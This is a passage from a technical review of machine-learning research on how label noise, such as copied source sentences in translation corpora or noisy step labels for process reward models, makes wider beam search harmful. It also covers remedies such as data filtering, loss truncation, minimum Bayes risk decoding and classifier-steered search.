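A better test would vary noise and ambiguity together. Researchers could start with a carefully checked corpus, shorten the sources as Riley and Chiang did, and add copied or truncated targets at several rates, including zero. They would train each model with and without label smoothing, on different amounts of data, and use exact search to find the modes. If bad modes appeared without added noise and became rarer with more data, the cause would be a poor fit. If they appeared only above a certain noise rate, and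 that rate fell as the sources got shorter, the low-entropy noise theory would be right. Riley and Chiang varied ambiguity after removing copies, and Ott and colleagues varied copies but not ambiguity, but nobody seems to have varied both in one experiment.

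## Tests of remedies in the data, the training and the search

Until someone varies noise and ambiguity together, remedies offer another way to test whether label noise makes wide beams harmful. If noise is the cause, removing the wrong targets, or blocking the outputs that come from them, should make wider beams useful again. A higher score at a single beam width is weaker evidence, because a remedy can improve every output without changing the effect of widening the beam. Most studies of remedies use only one width.

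### Filtering the data and discarding copies

Ott and colleagues trained models on three versions of the WMT'17 English–German data and compared how they translated a news test set with beams of different widths. The full version has 5.9 million sentence pairs. The clean version is the copy-free news-commentary part that they also used for their noise experiment. For the filtered version, they scored the data with a model trained on the clean part and removed the low-scoring pairs, which left 4 million.

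As the beam widened, BLEU rose for the model trained on the clean data but fell for the one trained on the full data, and filtering removed much of that loss. A model that has never seen a copied target should give copies a very low probability, so this kind of filter ranks them near the bottom, whereas the filters that Fernando and colleagues examined, which compare the meanings of the source and target sentences, rank them at the top.

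This comparison can't isolate the effect of the copies, though. Filtering removed 1.9 million pairs, almost a third of the total. If copies were as common as in the WMT'14 data, at most about 120,000 of the removed pairs were copies. The others could have been mismatched sentences, fragments, or good translations of text unlike news commentary. A model trained on a narrower range of text may also concentrate its probability on fewer translations of each sentence, which would make a copy less likely to be the mode. The clean version differs even more from the full one, since it is less than a twentieth of the size and covers a single genre.

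The second remedy is a search rule that discards any finished candidate that overlaps with the source by 50% or more. This also removed much of the loss from wide beams. Because the model and its training data stayed the same, copied outputs must have caused that part of the loss, wherever the model had learned to copy. Using the filter and the rule together gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU points higher than the model trained on the full data.

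The rule acts only on finished candidates, so unfinished copies still take up places in the beam that translations could have had. It would also reject a correct output that mostly repeats the source, such as a list of names. When Borgeaud and Emerson discarded partial copies at beam width 100, more than half of the loss remained.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of filtered and unfiltered data across beam widths.

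### Dropping suspicious examples during training

A developer can also leave the corpus alone and have the training procedure skip examples that look wrong. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, skip the examples that the model finds hardest to predict. Their main task was writing headlines for news texts. They read 300 training headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. The method has three steps:

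1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss, so that the losses become informative.
2. Keep a record of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the value that separates a chosen share with the highest losses from the rest. Update this value every 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above the cut-off to zero, so that it has no influence on the model.

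Kang and Hashimoto then sampled several headlines per text and picked one from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers gave these headlines an average score of 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for beam search with an ordinary model and 3.63 for the human headlines. They used beam search only as a baseline and did not vary its width.

Loss truncation, which removes high-loss examples from training, is poorly suited to copied sources. Once a model has learned that 1% of targets are copies, a whole copied target has a loss of about 6.6 bits, nearly all of it at the first token. A correct translation of 20 tokens has a loss of about 28 bits at 1.4 bits per token, the average for the English–French model of Ott and colleagues. The high likelihood that makes a copy the mode also puts it among the lowest-loss examples in the corpus, so loss truncation keeps it. The method could remove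 copies only early in training, before the model has learned to produce them.

*Error Norm Truncation* tests loss truncation on added copies and proposes an alternative that judges single tokens. For each target token, it measures the distance between the model's probabilities p and a vector e that has a one for the target token and zeros elsewhere:

error norm = ‖p − e‖₂

Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives another token 0.80, the error norm is about 1.27. If it spreads the rest evenly over 99 tokens, the norm is about 1. The loss is the same in both cases, but the norm is higher when the model strongly predicts a different token. The method ignores the 10% of tokens with the highest norms. In a copied target, the first word should have a high norm. A model that never learns to begin a copy could still learn to continue one, but beam search would rarely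 start the copy.

The table gives BLEU scores for Transformers trained on a million English–French pairs with copies added.

| Copies added, relative to clean corpus | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error norm truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

Loss truncation made little difference, as expected if it seldom removes copies. Error norm truncation recovered about half of the lost performance at the highest noise level. With 10% of copies added, both methods did worse than ordinary training, which is discouraging because real corpora usually have fewer copies than that.

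The score also fell much less with ordinary training here than in the experiment by Khayrallah and Koehn, where adding 10% of copies cut it by more than half. Part of the difference may be due to the many short sentences in the English–French data, for which a copy is less likely to be the mode. The English–French experiment did not vary the beam width, so it can't show whether either method would have made wide beams safe.

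*MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025), a more recent method, has the same limitation. It filters training examples while fine-tuning models for programming tasks. It fits a mixture of bell curves to their losses to separate a low-loss group from a high-loss one, and drops examples that look persistently noisy after a few passes through the data. In the main test, models wrote short descriptions of Python code, and random tokens replaced 5, 10 or 15% of the training descriptions. The table gives the BLEU scores.

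| Model | No noise, ordinary training | 15% noise, ordinary training | 15% noise, MANTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.24 | 17.69 | 18.14 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.71 | 16.86 | 17.77 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 14.82 | 11.45 | 11.24 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 14.66 | 13.60 | 14.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.94 | 2.66 | 9.51 |

Qwen2.5-Coder gained the most. CodeLlama scored slightly lower with MANTRA at every noise level, and much lower without noise, where its score fell from 14.82 to 12.35. Oddly, of the three large models, CodeLlama had the losses that most clearly separated clean from noisy descriptions. In a second task, sorting code changes by purpose, MANTRA improved all five models by 0.1 to 9.6 points when 15% of the labels were wrong. The test set for that task had only 88 examples.

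Random tokens are high-entropy noise, so no model can learn to predict them. After ten passes through data with 5% noise, CodeBERT's average loss was 4.00 on the noisy descriptions and 2.05 on the clean ones. MANTRA depends on this difference in loss, which copies would probably eliminate or even reverse. The results are useful to people with messy data, but Zhao and colleagues tested neither copies nor different beam widths, so the results do little to explain why wide beams fail.

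The data selection in Adaptive-SeqKD may also fail to exclude copies, since it favours pairs that the teacher model reproduces with confidence.

### Choosing the most typical candidate

Minimum Bayes risk decoding accepts that the model's probabilities include some noise and changes how the system chooses an output. It needs a similarity measure u, such as BLEU or another score of overlap. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) gives the ideal rule as

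y* = argmax over y′ of Σ P(y | x) · u(y, y′), summed over all outputs y

Each candidate y′ gets its average similarity to everything the model might produce, weighted by probability. Nobody can sum over all outputs, so practical systems draw n random samples s₁, …, sₙ, use them both as candidates and as the basis for comparison, and choose

ŷ = argmax over sᵢ of (1/n) Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Suppose a model can output only a copy of the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung" or one of three English translations. The copy has a similarity of 0.1 to each translation. "The train is late" has a similarity of 0.7 to "The train is delayed" and 0.8 to "The train is running late", and the last two have a similarity of 0.6 to each other.

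| Candidate | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Der Zug hat Verspätung | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| The train is late | 0.25 | 0.615 |
| The train is delayed | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| The train is running late | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The copy is the most probable output, so an exact search would return it. Its expected similarity is 0.30 · 1 + 0.70 · 0.1 = 0.37, most of which comes from its similarity to itself. The translations are more similar to one another, so "The train is late" has the highest expected similarity and is chosen.

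The same calculation shows how much noise the method can withstand. Let ε be the probability of the copy, s the average similarity between two translations, and d the similarity between the copy and a translation. If there are so many translations that each one's own probability is negligible, the copy scores ε + (1 − ε)d and a typical translation scores (1 − ε)s + εd. The copy wins when

ε/(1 − ε) > (s − d)/(1 − d)

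If d is zero, this becomes ε > s/(1 + s). This threshold depends only on how similar the translations are to one another. Unlike the threshold for an exact search, it does not fall as the number of correct outputs grows. The average BLEU score between random samples from the models of Ott and colleagues was 28.6 for French and 24.2 for German. If s takes these values, the copy would need about 22% of the probability to be chosen in French and about 19% in German.

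Müller and Sennrich ran the most direct test by applying MBR decoding to the same models that had exaggerated copying with a beam of width 5. They used up to 100 samples and a similarity measure based on short character sequences. With about 10% of copies in the training data, MBR decoding copied fewer than 10% of the test sentences, compared with about 50% for beam search. Most of the excess copying therefore came from searching for a probable output. They add that their setting is artificial, because copies are easy to remove from real data.

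They varied the number of samples but not the beam width. On data without added copies, MBR translations improved steadily as the samples increased from 5 to 100, with no sign of the decline that wide beams cause. On test sentences similar to the training data, this improvement brought MBR decoding close to beam search but not past it. When they trained a model on medical text and tested it on four other kinds of text, MBR decoding did better than beam search on two of them. It also produced fewer translations unrelated to the source. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from avoiding bad outputs, so it would help little with a model that rarely produces them.

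The results of MBR decoding also depend on the similarity measure. In German-to-French translation, the references averaged 20.2 tokens and the beam search outputs 19.6. The average for MBR outputs ranged from 18.0 tokens, with a measure that mostly penalises extra material, to 20.9, with one that mostly penalises missing material. No measure was best on every evaluation score, and each tended to do well on the score it resembled. MBR decoding still overused common words, though less than beam search did.

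The formula for the threshold suggests when MBR decoding would choose a wrong output as well:

- **Noise concentrated in one kind of text:** Copies might make up 1% of a corpus but most of the targets for website menus. For a menu item, the copy would then be the typical output.
- **Correct outputs that differ from one another:** Two good sonnets on the same subject may share almost no word sequences. With a similarity of 0.02 between them, a refusal or a placeholder with 2% of the probability would win.
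- **A measure that ignores the language:** A multilingual measure of meaning might consider a German sentence closer to its English translations than those are to one another. Then d would be greater than s, and the copy would win whenever it was among the samples. A copy with a probability of 1% appears at least once among 100 samples in 63% of cases.

Müller and Sennrich suggested that later work use measures based on trained neural networks, but nobody seems to have tested them on models trained on data with added copies. The third case is therefore a prediction, though the meaning-based filters that rank copied sentences first are a similar case.

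Recent work has mostly improved the method's theory and extended it. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the choice approaches the best possible one at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. In several cases this is faster than the rate for choosing the most probable output. But if copies exceed the threshold, more samples only make the wrong choice more certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* extends the method to account for uncertainty about the model's weights. This could reduce errors that differ from one trained model to the next, but models trained on the same copies would probably all learn to copy.

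*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compares MBR decoding with beam search at widths of 1, 5 and 20. With Whisper large-v3 on English speech, the beam search scores hardly changed with width, possibly because speech recognition has low ambiguity. The stock phrases that Barański and colleagues saw more often with wider beams came from clips with added non-speech sounds.

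MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because it compares every sample with every other, about 10,000 comparisons for 100 samples. Beam search is still common in translation, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, so remedies that keep it remain useful.

### Steering the beam

Yoshida and colleagues keep the search for a probable output but restrict it to outputs with a chosen property a, such as a particular length. The search should then rank partial outputs by the sum of log p(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎, a). An ordinary model doesn't supply these probabilities, but Bayes' rule expresses them through ones that are easier to estimate:

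p(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎, a) = p(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) · P(a | x, y₁…yᵢ) / P(a | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

When the logarithms are added up, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. Only the last numerator and the first denominator remain, and the first denominator, P(a | x), is the same for every candidate. Without it, the score is

score(y₁…yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + log P(a | x, y₁…yₜ)

The first term is the usual beam search score. A separate classifier, trained on partial outputs, estimates the second. Only its latest estimate counts, so its errors do not build up over the sentence.

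With a perfect classifier for label noise, this remedy would make the search behave as if the model had learned from clean data alone. If the property is "not noise", the second term is log(1 − π), where π is the probability that a target with this beginning is noise. Multiplying the likelihood of a partial output by 1 − π gives (1 − ε) times its probability under the clean distribution. In the example of the copy that begins "Die Regierung hat", the first word has a likelihood of 0.011, but a target that begins with it has a 91% chance of being noise, so its weight falls to about 0.001. After the second word, the weight is about one in a million. The copy would therefore fall further behind the translations as it gets longer, whereas in an ordinary beam search it gains on them.

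Yoshida and colleagues built a classifier for length, though not one for copies. They used it with their Chinese–English model and gave the search the length of the human reference, which a real system would not know. Widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised BLEU from 17.3 to 17.8 and BLEURT, a trained measure of closeness in meaning, from 63.9 to 64.9. A simpler method, which forbade the end marker until the output reached the right length, gave a similar BLEU score but a BLEURT score about three to four points lower, often because the output broke off in mid-sentence. This method also improved with the wider beam. As with other length corrections, wider beams helped once outputs of the wrong length were excluded, but the experiment doesn't show why the model favoured those outputs.

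For LLaMA-7B, length alone was not enough, because its bad modes also included repeated prompts and stray typesetting code. Yoshida and colleagues generated answers to 14,000 instructions and labelled an answer good if it was not empty and scored above a cut-off on a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. They labelled the other 82.4% bad. They then trained the classifier on these labels and compared the two searches on 248 new instructions with a beam width of 5.

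| Judge | Preferred the conditional search | Tie | Preferred ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The evaluation by the reward model is partly circular, since the model's scores also supplied the labels. Even when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the conditional search had the higher reward in 59.9% of cases and the lower in 19%, so its advantage did not come only from avoiding empty answers. But the classifier learned to recognise good answers in general, not just to reject degenerate ones. The experiment also used only one beam width and a model compressed to 4-bit weights. Yoshida and colleagues regard it as a sign of potential and leave a purer version to later work.

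Language-informed beam search provides the missing comparison of widths, for outputs in the wrong language. Yang and colleagues add a program that identifies the language of a text to the search of their multilingual model. They rank partial outputs by

log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + α · log P(target language | y₁…yₜ)

With α = 1, this is the score Yoshida and colleagues derived, where the property is being in the right language. Yang and colleagues tried different values of α on development data, found that all values from 0.8 to 1.2 worked about equally well, and used 0.9 for the WMT tests. Across twelve translation directions without English, the share of outputs in the wrong language fell from 22.9% to 7.7% at beam width 5, and the average BLEU score rose from 12.1 to 13.1. The table gives BLEU scores for two directions, with the share of outputs in the wrong language in brackets.

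| Direction and search | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–French, ordinary | 17.3 (23.1%) | 16.1 (31.7%) | 14.3 (41.4%) |
| German–French, language-informed | 20.7 (1.1%) | 20.9 (1.2%) | 20.7 (1.1%) |
| Czech–German, ordinary | 15.4 (12.3%) | 15.0 (17.4%) | 14.2 (22.0%) |
| Czech–German, language-informed | 16.2 (1.6%) | 16.4 (1.7%) | 16.2 (1.5%) |

Blocking outputs in the wrong language removed the whole decline up to width 20, which is strong evidence that these outputs caused it. Wider beams were no longer harmful, but they brought almost no gain. Cohen and Beck's limit on improbable tokens had much the same result.

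The method's success doesn't show that label noise causes wrong-language outputs, and Yang and colleagues suspect poor calibration instead. A language filter would block a French output in a German translation whether the output came from a wrong target in the training data or from too little training on that language pair. To separate these causes, someone would have to remove the wrong-language targets, retrain the model and widen the beam again.

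The method also takes 3.5 times as long as ordinary beam search, even with 20 processors for the language checks. It can only choose among the candidates that the model produces. In translations from Turkish to Gujarati, which both had little training data, 47.2% of the outputs were still in the wrong language, down from 73.7%.

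## Beam search over reasoning steps with noisy scores

A classifier that steers the beam adds a second score to the model's own likelihood. Some systems for mathematical and scientific problems instead rank candidates only by a second model's scores. Their beam search also uses larger units, whole reasoning steps that are usually about a paragraph long. Wrong labels in the scoring model's training data can harm this search even if the model that writes the steps was trained on flawless data.

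Beam search over reasoning steps differs from ordinary beam search in two ways. It can rank partial solutions by any score, not just their likelihood. It also considers only a few next steps for each partial solution, sampled from the language model, rather than every token in the vocabulary. A bad step can therefore be selected only if the model happens to generate it. A continuation with a probability of 1%, such as the start of a copied source sentence, would appear in a pool of 16 candidates only about 15% of the time.

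The score that takes the least compute is the language model's own likelihood, usually averaged over the tokens. The main alternative is a process reward model, a network trained to predict whether each step is correct.

### How sampling labels a step

People can label steps by hand, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers use sampling instead. A "completer" model continues the solution from a given step 8 or 16 times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. Developers usually label the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

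This tests whether the completer can still solve the problem, which is a different question from whether the step is correct. A strong completer may repair a mistake, so that the wrong step gets a positive label. A weak one may fail after a perfectly good step. If each continuation succeeds with probability r, the chance of a positive label from N continuations is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With 16 continuations, a step from which only one attempt in twenty succeeds still has a 56% chance of a positive label.

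Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that sampled labels agreed with human ones on only 61 to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, and a reward model trained on sampled labels gave this step 88.9 points out of 100. In another, the same model gave only 40.3 points to a correct conversion from base 3.

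The errors follow patterns. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four completers label solutions in which people had already marked the first error. Labels that put the error too early were mostly on problems the completer seldom solved. With a strong completer, labels that put it too late were mostly on problems it usually solved. A reward model can learn such patterns, and Ding and colleagues found that without any correction it quickly overfitted the noisy labels.

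### What the noise does to training

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied reward models for problems with images. Their training set has 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, each labelled from 16 continuations. To analyse the noise, they assume that each label flips with probability η. If a step is correct with probability q, the average squared size of its effect on training is then proportional to

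(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

They treat the first term as useful signal and the second as noise. For a step with even odds of being correct, the two terms always sum to 0.25, but with 10% of labels flipped, 0.10 of that is noise.

Steps from which only a few continuations succeeded are the most likely to have a false positive label. Li and colleagues therefore trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different quarters of the data and tested how well it distinguished correct steps from wrong ones. The last column gives the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

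| Training data | Steps labelled wrong | Average success rate of continuations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 3.6% | 86% | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 3.6% | 86% | 63.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 60% | 64.2 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both kinds of label | 11.0% | 72% | 64.7 |

The two quarters of the data with many wrong steps scored higher than the random quarter, and the one with more reliable positive labels did better. When Li and colleagues selected for both a mixture of labels and reliable positive ones, the score rose to 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 for the full data. This was only about 0.8 points higher than selecting for mixture alone. Relabelling the doubtful steps as wrong, by requiring at least three successes instead of one, lowered the score on the full data to 63.0, probably because many correct steps in hard problems also have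 low success rates.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 16 complete answers, but they did not test beam search. On four benchmarks, the model trained on the selected quarter of the data picked correct answers 0.7 to 2.0 points more often than the one trained on all of it.

### The theory of a largest useful beam

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, asked how wide a beam can usefully be when the scores are noisy. They write the score of candidate i as

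Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where μᵢ is its true quality and εᵢ is a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. One candidate in a pool of n is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ.

The score of any single candidate is right on average, but the highest of many scores tends to be one with a lucky error. For a large pool, the best wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) in this way. The correct candidate gains nothing on average, since there is only one of it. Setting the gain equal to Δ gives the size of pool at which the best wrong score catches up:

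n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Their version of beam search generates k continuations for each of the k partial solutions. This gives a pool of k² candidates, so the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider beam. But the formula is too strict for small pools because its approximation overstates the gain from lucky errors. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.33σ, while a more exact formula in the same paper gives about 1.77σ.

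### Random errors and shared errors

If the scoring errors are independent and equally large, choosing the top-scoring candidate is more likely to yield the correct one than a random draw from the same pool. This holds even when the best wrong score exceeds the correct candidate's score on average, because the best wrong score belongs to a different candidate each time. The correct candidate is still more likely to win than any other single candidate.

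The table shows this for Δ/σ = 1, where the theory allows no search. The middle columns are based on Dalal and colleagues' assumption that exactly one candidate is correct. In the last two columns, each candidate instead has an even chance of being correct.

| Pool | One correct: random draw | One correct: top score | Even chance: random draw | Even chance: top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 50% | 74% |
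| 16 | 6% | 26% | 50% | 86% |

When the pool contains only one correct candidate, accuracy falls as the pool grows only because every added candidate is wrong. A language model that samples more steps will normally add correct ones too. The top-scoring candidate is then more likely to be correct in a larger pool, since under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. This applies to a single round of selection; over several rounds, the result also depends on how varied the surviving solutions are.

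Dalal and colleagues describe n̂ as a cautious limit beyond which search may still help, but they also say that search beyond it "is expected to degrade performance". Their assumptions support only the first claim. For a wider search to do worse than a single sample, the scoring errors must favour wrong candidates. For example, the scores of wrong candidates might vary more than those of correct ones, so that wrong candidates get most of the top scores in a large pool, or the scorer might consistently overrate a particular mistake.

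Suppose that 5% of sampled steps contain a mistake that the reward model always rates above a correct step. The highest-scoring step in a pool of 4 then contains the mistake 19% of the time, and in a pool of 16 it does so 56% of the time. A larger pool makes the search more likely to select the mistake, much as a wider beam is more likely to keep a copied source sentence.

A reward model is a fixed function of the text, so candidates with the same mistake get much the same undeserved score. Their errors are therefore not independent, although Dalal and colleagues say they are because the system samples and scores each candidate separately. Label noise can cause these shared errors. If completers routinely repair a certain mistake, sampling will repeatedly label it correct, and the reward model can learn to score it highly. Random label errors on similar steps would partly cancel out, just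 as scattered wrong targets seldom displace a good translation.

Bodner offers an analogy from labelled examples in prompts. When 30% of the available examples were mislabelled, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 points if they came from the three options most similar to the correct one.

### Likelihood and reward scores at widths 1 to 4

To test their theory, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and ran each setting three times. The scorer was either the model's average log-probability per token over the whole text so far or Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on sampled labels for mathematics. At width 1, the model writes one sample per step, so there is no selection. The table gives the percentage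 of correct answers.

| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Likelihood | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Likelihood | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Likelihood | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

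Increasing the beam width from 1 to 4 with likelihood scoring left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two models by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With reward model scoring, the same increase raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The losses are somewhat uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

The experiment shows that the choice of scorer matters, but it does not test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, which they call "not directly observable". They inferred that the largest useful width was 1 for likelihood, because no wider beam helped, and at least 4 for the reward model, because accuracy was highest at that width. Almost any pattern of results would fit some value of Δ/σ. They suggest estimating the ratio from the scores of correct and incorrect candidates on problems with known answers,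 but did not do so.

The flat result for Qwen2.5 is what an uninformative score would produce. The losses for Llama and Mistral, if they are real, suggest that scoring by likelihood favoured wrong reasoning. That is plausible, because repetitive or generic text can have a high average likelihood, but nobody checked which kinds of step received high scores.

Dalal and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence from Mistral's answers to biology questions. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and the beam of width 4 was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the higher likelihood. But beam search selects for likelihood, so its solutions would probably also have the higher likelihood in cases where it corrected a mistake. They also found that the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections, which they take as a sign of a noisy scorer.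 Two equally good steps would also have similar scores, however, and averaging over the shared question and earlier steps shrinks the differences further.

The gains with Math-Shepherd show that a reward model trained on noisy labels can still be a useful guide, even outside mathematics. These gains may not continue at greater beam widths. The researchers did not test beyond width 4 because a single run on one subject at that width took about a week on one graphics processor.

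*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search did better than repeated sampling without guidance at first but fell behind at larger scales. The paper attributes this to scorers that discard every valid path. This is a weaker result than the decline in translation, because a search can fall behind repeated sampling while still improving.

### A language model as the judge

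A general language model can also score partial answers if it has a list of criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended questions in science and medicine. At each step, the judging model scored every partial answer from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good complete answer. A separate, larger model graded the final answers. The table compares these final answers with answers the same models wrote without search.

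| Subject and model | Judge | No search | 4 candidates, keep 1 | 8 candidates, keep 2 | 20 candidates, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen2.5 1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Science, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
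| Medicine, Qwen2.5 1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3-30B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

A larger search did better in every row, the opposite of the beam search curse. Yet on the science questions, Llama's answers were worse with search than without it at every size. If the judge's errors were only random, choosing among four candidates should not have lowered the score by 9 to 15 points. The judge's scores may have poorly predicted which partial answers would turn out well, or writing in separate steps may have harmed the answers. When the judges chose among complete answers, their choices scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, so the stepwise search seems to be the problem.

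The test changed the number of candidates and the beam width together, so it can't separate their effects. The judges also saw the grading criteria, which a system in ordinary use often wouldn't have. The study did not vary label noise.

### Changing the labels and measuring the choice

Xie and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of noisy step labels on selection. They started with 128,000 solutions and labeled each step using eight continuations. To remove false positives, they used a language model to find successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question, and stopped counting these as successes. They then trained another model in several rounds, replacing labels that differed strongly from its predictions. They used each reward model to choose among eight complete answers to the same mathematics problems.

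| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No choice, one greedy answer | 72.7% |
| Reward model, original labels | 71.5% |
| Reward model, corrected labels | 74.7% |
| Reward model, corrected labels and repeated relabelling | 75.9% |
| Most common of the eight answers | 75.8% |

The correction raised accuracy by 3.2 points, although in a separate check it raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. This fits the idea that repeated false positives do harm out of proportion to their number. With the original labels, the chosen answers were slightly worse than greedy ones. This does not prove the choice was harmful, because greedy answers can be better than the average random sample, and the study does not report how good the average sample was.

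Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that reward models trained on different kinds of labels were about equally good at choosing among answers but differed widely at finding errors. They trained one model on sampled labels and another on a language model's verdicts for the same 860,000 solutions. A third used human labels for a smaller set. In choosing among eight answers, the model trained on sampled labels scored 65.9%, the one trained on the language model's verdicts 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. All three were slightly below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. At finding the first wrong step, their F1 scores were 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5, respectively.

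This is partly because the choice counts as a success whenever the final answer is right. Many solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps, and a reward model that detects the faults may reject them. The two studies also used different language models, problems and amounts of data, so it isn't clear which of these explains their disagreement.

In a separate test of stepwise search, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight candidates at each step and kept only the best. Accuracy rose from 57.4% with a single sample to between 62.2% and 66.6%, depending on which of three reward models they used. The reward models differed in size and training as well as labels, so labels alone may not explain the spread.

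*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) varied the noise more directly, in a method that learns to score steps from labels on whole solutions. When the researchers replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labeled "correct", the F1 score for finding errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring about average performance, but the study did not test search, which depends on the few candidates with the highest scores.

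No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the label noise in a process reward model's training data and then widened the beam. A direct test would train two reward models on the same steps with the same share of wrong labels. The wrong labels would be spread at random for one model and concentrated on a particular mistake for the other. If search becomes harmful because of shared errors, random noise should only reduce the gain from a wider beam, whereas concentrated noise should eventually turn that gain into a loss.
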